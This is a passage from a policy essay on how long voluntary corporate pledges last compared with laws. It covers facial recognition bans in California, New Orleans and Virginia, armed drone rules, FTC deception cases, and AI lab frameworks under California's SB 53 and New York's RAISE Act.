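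Under Turner's framework, a government could also still buy AI for logistics, translation or missile defence, and would have to look elsewhere only for the forbidden uses. That should make governments more willing to accept a supplier with red lines. The Pentagon refused much the same terms from Anthropic, but it was also trying to set a rule for every supplier. A customer that only wanted a good product might have accepted Anthropic's two limits, as the Pentagon did at first.

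## When law takes over from a pledge

When one supplier refuses a customer, the customer can go to another, as the Israeli military unit apparently planned to do after it left Microsoft. A law that bans the use for everyone prevents this. In the survival condition, a ban raises L, the legal penalty for breaking a pledge, and lowers G, because a company gains little by offering police a product they cannot legally use. Two milder kinds of law let companies set their own limits. One punishes false promises to the public, and the other requires companies to follow the policies they publish.

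### California's body-camera ban

California's governor signed AB 1215 on 8 October 2019, a little over three months after Axon promised to keep face matching off its body cameras. From January 2020, the law barred the state's police from using facial recognition or other biometric surveillance on officers' cameras. The text, in LegiScan's *CA AB1215* (2019), closed several gaps in Axon's promise. It covered footage as well as cameras, so police could not record first and search for faces later with a separate program. They also could not ask another agency or a private company to run the search. Anyone could ask a court to stop a violation. Because the ban bound the police, it applied to cameras made by any company. Like Axon's ethics board, the legislators made an exception for software that blurs faces before footage is released.

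They also gave reasons that better software would not remove. Besides finding that facial recognition misidentified women, young people and people of colour, they said it was like making everyone show photo identification at all times and would turn body cameras into "roving surveillance systems". Axon never adopted these last two objections.

The law seems to have changed police behaviour before it took effect. In December 2019, San Diego announced that it would shut down a large facial recognition programme, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2023), which campaigns for limits on government power.

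Yet the ban lasted less than half as long as Axon's promise, because the legislature had set it to expire on 1 January 2023. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald editorial *Police body cams should not be tools of surveillance* (2022) blamed pressure from police agencies for the time limit. A bill to make the ban permanent, SB 1038, came to a vote in the state Senate on 26 May 2022. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 1038* (2022), 19 senators voted for it and 9 against, but it failed because a bill in the 40-seat chamber needs 21 votes to pass, even if some members don't vote. The Senate agreed to reconsider the bill but shelved it the next day.

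In 2023, a second attempt would have restored the ban for ten years. It passed the Assembly by 41 votes to 17 and a Senate committee by 4 to 1, but went to the Senate's inactive file that September (LegiScan, *CA AB1034*, 2023). In August 2024, legislators also let a bill die that would have permitted government use of the technology, the third such rejection in five years, according to *Once Again, California Refused to Endorse Face Surveillance* (Cramer-Mowder and Cagle, 2024).

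Axon's promise therefore outlasted the law by almost three years, from January 2023 until the Edmonton trial. During that time, it did more than any state law to keep face matching off Californian officers' cameras.

### Bans that New Orleans and Virginia loosened

The New Orleans city council voted 6–1 in December 2020 to ban facial recognition. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, the news site had revealed a month earlier that city police were using the technology through the FBI and the state police, after years of denials. Homicides then rose, and were 67 per cent higher over two years than over the previous two, according to Carrier Management (2022). The police superintendent asked the council to repeal the ban.

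In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to let police request facial recognition searches in violent crime investigations, as POLICE Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022) reported. Two weeks later it added safeguards but dropped the main proposed one, a requirement that a judge approve each request. The judges had objected that they did not know enough about the technology, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

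Even the looser law, which forbade police to use facial recognition as a "surveillance tool", did not stop officers from receiving live alerts from Project NOLA, the private camera network that the Washington Post exposed in 2025. The superintendent paused the alerts that April and asked the council to relax the rules, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The council ultimately declined to authorise the arrangement. But *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) cites emails, obtained by a privacy researcher, in which officers were still sending photographs to the network in November 2025. The department dismissed the researcher's complaints by arguing that these requests were not a "use" of facial recognition, an argument that California's definition would have ruled out.

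Virginia's ban was even shorter. From July 2021, local and campus police needed the legislature's explicit permission to use facial recognition. Within eight months lawmakers had voted to lift the ban, and several said they had always seen it as temporary, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022). The House of Delegates rejected the replacement bill by 46 votes to 53, reconsidered, and passed an amended version six days later by 54 to 42.

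Under the replacement, which took effect in July 2022, police may not use the technology for surveillance or cite a match as probable cause for a warrant, and an operator who runs an unauthorised search commits a crime. The software must score at least 98 per cent "true positives" across all demographic groups in federal tests, according to LegiScan's *VA SB741* (2022). Axon's ethics board had never set such a threshold. But software could meet this standard and still produce many false positives.

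The table compares these laws with two company pledges.

| Limit | Began | Ended | Years | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia: local police need the legislature's permission | July 2021 | July 2022 | 1.0 | Reversed |
| Baltimore: a moratorium for businesses and most city agencies, but not the police | Mid-2021 | December 2022 | About 1.5 | Lapsed |
| New Orleans: no facial recognition | December 2020 | July 2022 | 1.6 | Reversed |
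| California: none on body cameras | January 2020 | January 2023 | 3.0 | Lapsed |
| Oregon: none on body cameras | 2017 | | At least 7 | Held |
| Axon: none on body cameras | June 2019 | December 2025 | 6.4 | Lapsed |
| Microsoft: no sales to US police | June 2020 | | 6.5 so far | Held |

The first four laws in the table were included because they ended, so they don't show that pledges generally outlive laws. Most other laws have fared better. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* reports that about 18 American cities had banned police facial recognition by the end of 2020, that five more followed in 2021, and that only some have since repealed their bans. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) counts 12 states with limits in 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024, with California the only setback. Two of the newer laws,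 in Montana and Utah, require a warrant.

Concern about crime eroded these laws in roughly the way military demand eroded Google's weapons ban. Baltimore's moratorium expired as the city passed 300 homicides for the eighth year in a row, and a councilman who wanted a permanent ban told Baltimore Beat that the political will was missing. But legislators had to vote in public or let a published deadline pass, so opponents knew when to object and whom to blame. Amazon's customers had no such notice when the company narrowed its moratorium in its terms of service.

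### Armed drones

Congress restricted armed drones in October 2018, nearly two years before Skydio's pledge. Under Section 363 of that year's aviation act, nobody may fly a drone with a "dangerous weapon" attached unless the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises it. Each violation can cost up to $25,000, the FAA warned in *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019).

A dangerous weapon is anything that people use to cause death or serious injury, or that is "readily capable" of causing it. The definition clearly covers guns and grenades, and probably excludes most pepper spray. A Taser is harder to classify because it is meant to incapacitate but has sometimes killed, so a police force that wanted a Taser drone could argue that a Taser is not a dangerous weapon.

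The main exception, and a reasonable one, is that the FAA can grant permission. *Prohibition of Weapons on Drones*, an aviation lawyer's guide from Rupprecht Law, points out that the ban also covers drones that start controlled burns, drop explosives to set off avalanches or clear debris from power lines with flamethrowers. But Section 363 sets no standard for granting permission, so an administrator who favoured armed police drones could approve them without another vote in Congress.

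The section also applies to whoever flies the drone, not its maker. Skydio could sell a grenade release without breaking this law, as long as it did not fly the armed drone itself. The pledge had covered Skydio as the maker, so its loss removed a limit that the law does not replace.

State laws on armed police drones vary widely. In 2015 a North Dakota legislator, Rick Becker, proposed banning all weapons on police drones. The law that passed bans only lethal ones, so it permits tear gas, rubber bullets and Tasers, according to WRVO's *North Dakota Legalizes Armed Police Drones* (2015). Becker was unhappy with the result because he had wanted "a nice, red line". Oregon, Virginia and Wisconsin had already enacted outright bans, the ACLU noted at the time, while other states' drone laws did not mention weapons. North Dakota's current statute still refers only to "lethal weapons", according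 to Counsel Stack's *North Dakota § 29-29.4-05* (2026).

More states limit drone surveillance by police. At least 18 require a warrant for it, according to *Key Considerations for a Law Enforcement Drone Policy*, a guide from Lexipol, a company that writes policies for police. The guide's list does not include New York, California or Louisiana, so residents of New York City, Los Angeles and New Orleans depend more on the police's own rules, such as the New Orleans manual in which 404 Media reported a provision for weapons.

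Legislators are also paying for armed drones. Florida and Georgia have each approved about $550,000 for school pilots of the Campus Guardian Angel system (Education Week, 2026). Fewer than ten schools will test the drones, which can shoot pepper balls (Blad, 2026, *See The Drones States Are Testing to Stop School Shootings*). Section 363 may not be much of an obstacle, because the makers describe the drones as non-lethal and the FAA generally does not regulate flights inside buildings.

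### When a broken promise is deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, issued in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- the company makes a statement, or leaves something out, in a way that is likely to mislead
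- the consumer it is likely to mislead is acting reasonably in the circumstances
- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The agency applied this law to facial recognition in its 2021 case against Everalbum, which made the photo storage app Ever. According to the FTC's complaint, the company told users from July 2018 that it would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on. But until April 2019, the feature was on by default for everyone outside three American states and the European Union, and they could not turn it off. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts, despite a promise to delete them. The company had used faces from users' pictures to develop recognition software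 that it sold to businesses.

Everalbum settled and paid no fine, because the FTC usually cannot impose one for a first violation of Section 5. But the company had to delete former users' photographs and the algorithms it had built with the improperly obtained data. That penalty can hurt a company more than a fine, because it takes away what the company gained by breaking its pledge.

A company that openly withdraws a pledge usually doesn't break this law. If it meant the promise when it made it, kept it while it stood and then announced that it no longer applied, it misled nobody. For this reason, it would be hard to bring a case against Google for deleting its weapons ban, even though Google did not draw attention to the deletion. The FTC has set one limit. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised not to rent out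 customers' personal information, rented it out anyway, and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC objected to the rewriting as well as the original breach, because Gateway had applied the new policy to data it had collected under the old one.

By analogy, a drone maker that drops its no-weapons pledge could probably sell armed drones to new customers, but it might break the law if it used a software update to arm drones it had sold to a city while the pledge was in place. The city would still have to count as a consumer, and the pledge would have to have mattered to its purchase. A protester confronted by one of those drones would not have bought anything, and could not sue under Section 5 because only the FTC can enforce it, though some state consumer laws allow private lawsuits.

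Deception law therefore raises D, the loss a company suffers if it is caught secretly breaking a pledge, but barely changes the loss from openly withdrawing one. It gives companies a reason to be honest about ending a pledge but little reason to keep it.

### Laws that make AI labs follow their own policies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to making voluntary promises binding. AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework, so the state can act against a hidden breach without having to show that a consumer relied on the promise.

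A developer may still rewrite the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule would have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause in February 2026 as long as it explained why, which it did anyway. The rule would have more effect on a company that deletes pledges without mentioning them, as Google did with its exclusions, although those exclusions would not have belonged in such a framework.

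SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law largely doesn't cover a lab's refusal to let the Pentagon use its model for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

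One provision does cover usage policies, requiring a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish the "generally applicable" restrictions on the model's use. That makes a deleted ban easier to spot, since anyone can compare one release with the next. But the developer does not have to impose any restrictions, and an exception it negotiates with one customer is not generally applicable. Anthropic's contracts with government agencies and OpenAI's Pentagon agreement could stay as confidential as before.

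New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same focus as California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine starts at $1 million for a first violation. Neither law stops a lab from selling its model for a use it once ruled out.

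### When firms keep promises to police themselves

Both laws rely on companies to carry out policies they write themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when firms do this. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency had offered lower penalties to companies that looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. A company that took up the offer was in effect promising to police itself. Short and Toffel followed American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and tested which of those promises led to better compliance.

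Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a firm's own willingness to behave well but cannot replace enforcement.

The study is a limited guide to never-pledges. The facilities promised to act rather than refrain, and the Clean Air Act already bound them, whereas a drone maker that arms its products may break no law. Facilities also chose whether to take part, so those that followed through may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not capture. But the finding about surveillance fits the case of Microsoft, which acted against the Israeli unit only after journalists investigated. The poor results from firms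 with bad records also suggest that pledges are less dependable in the cases where the public most needs them.

SB 53 adds some legal pressure, since a prosecutor can now ask whether a lab followed its framework. But the law doesn't provide for inspectors, and a court can enforce only the parts of a framework that the company wrote in specific terms.

### Do pledges delay laws or prepare them?

Critics of voluntary promises worry that they make legislation seem unnecessary. Congress never passed the rules Amazon hoped for when it announced its moratorium, and busy legislators may well have found the matter less urgent once the largest sellers had stepped back. The timing loosely fits this account, since city bans slowed in 2021 and stopped in 2022. But rising homicides and police lobbying explain the slowdown at least as well, and legislators in New Orleans and Virginia talked about solving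 crimes rather than about Amazon.

More direct evidence shows that pledges helped legislators make their case. The ACLU of Southern California argued in 2019 that AB 1215 "codifies an emerging industry consensus", and cited Axon's promise of that June. For the 2022 renewal, the *SB 1038 Fact Sheet* from the Office of Senator Steven Bradford named Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Axon. The 2023 bill named the same companies in its formal findings, which LegiPlex (2023) reproduces. Legislators can use a pledge to answer the complaint that a ban would ruin an industry, because a ban costs the leading supplier nothing if it has already given up the product.

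Two of those three bills failed, however, so the argument had little influence once police wanted the technology. The 2023 findings also overstated the pledges. They described Microsoft, Amazon and IBM as having "forbidden sales of their face surveillance systems to law enforcement", but all three promises were narrower. Legislators who believed this description would have thought the market was more closed than it was.

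On balance, the pledges probably did more to prepare the way for laws than to delay them, but only for a short time. AB 1215 passed within months of Axon's promise, when Axon had no face-matching camera to defend. Once a company has started selling a product, it will lobby for it, and so will its customers. Armed police drones may be close to that stage. In May 2026, the House Appropriations Committee recommended letting schools spend certain federal safety grants on "American-made, non-lethal drone systems", according to Education Week.
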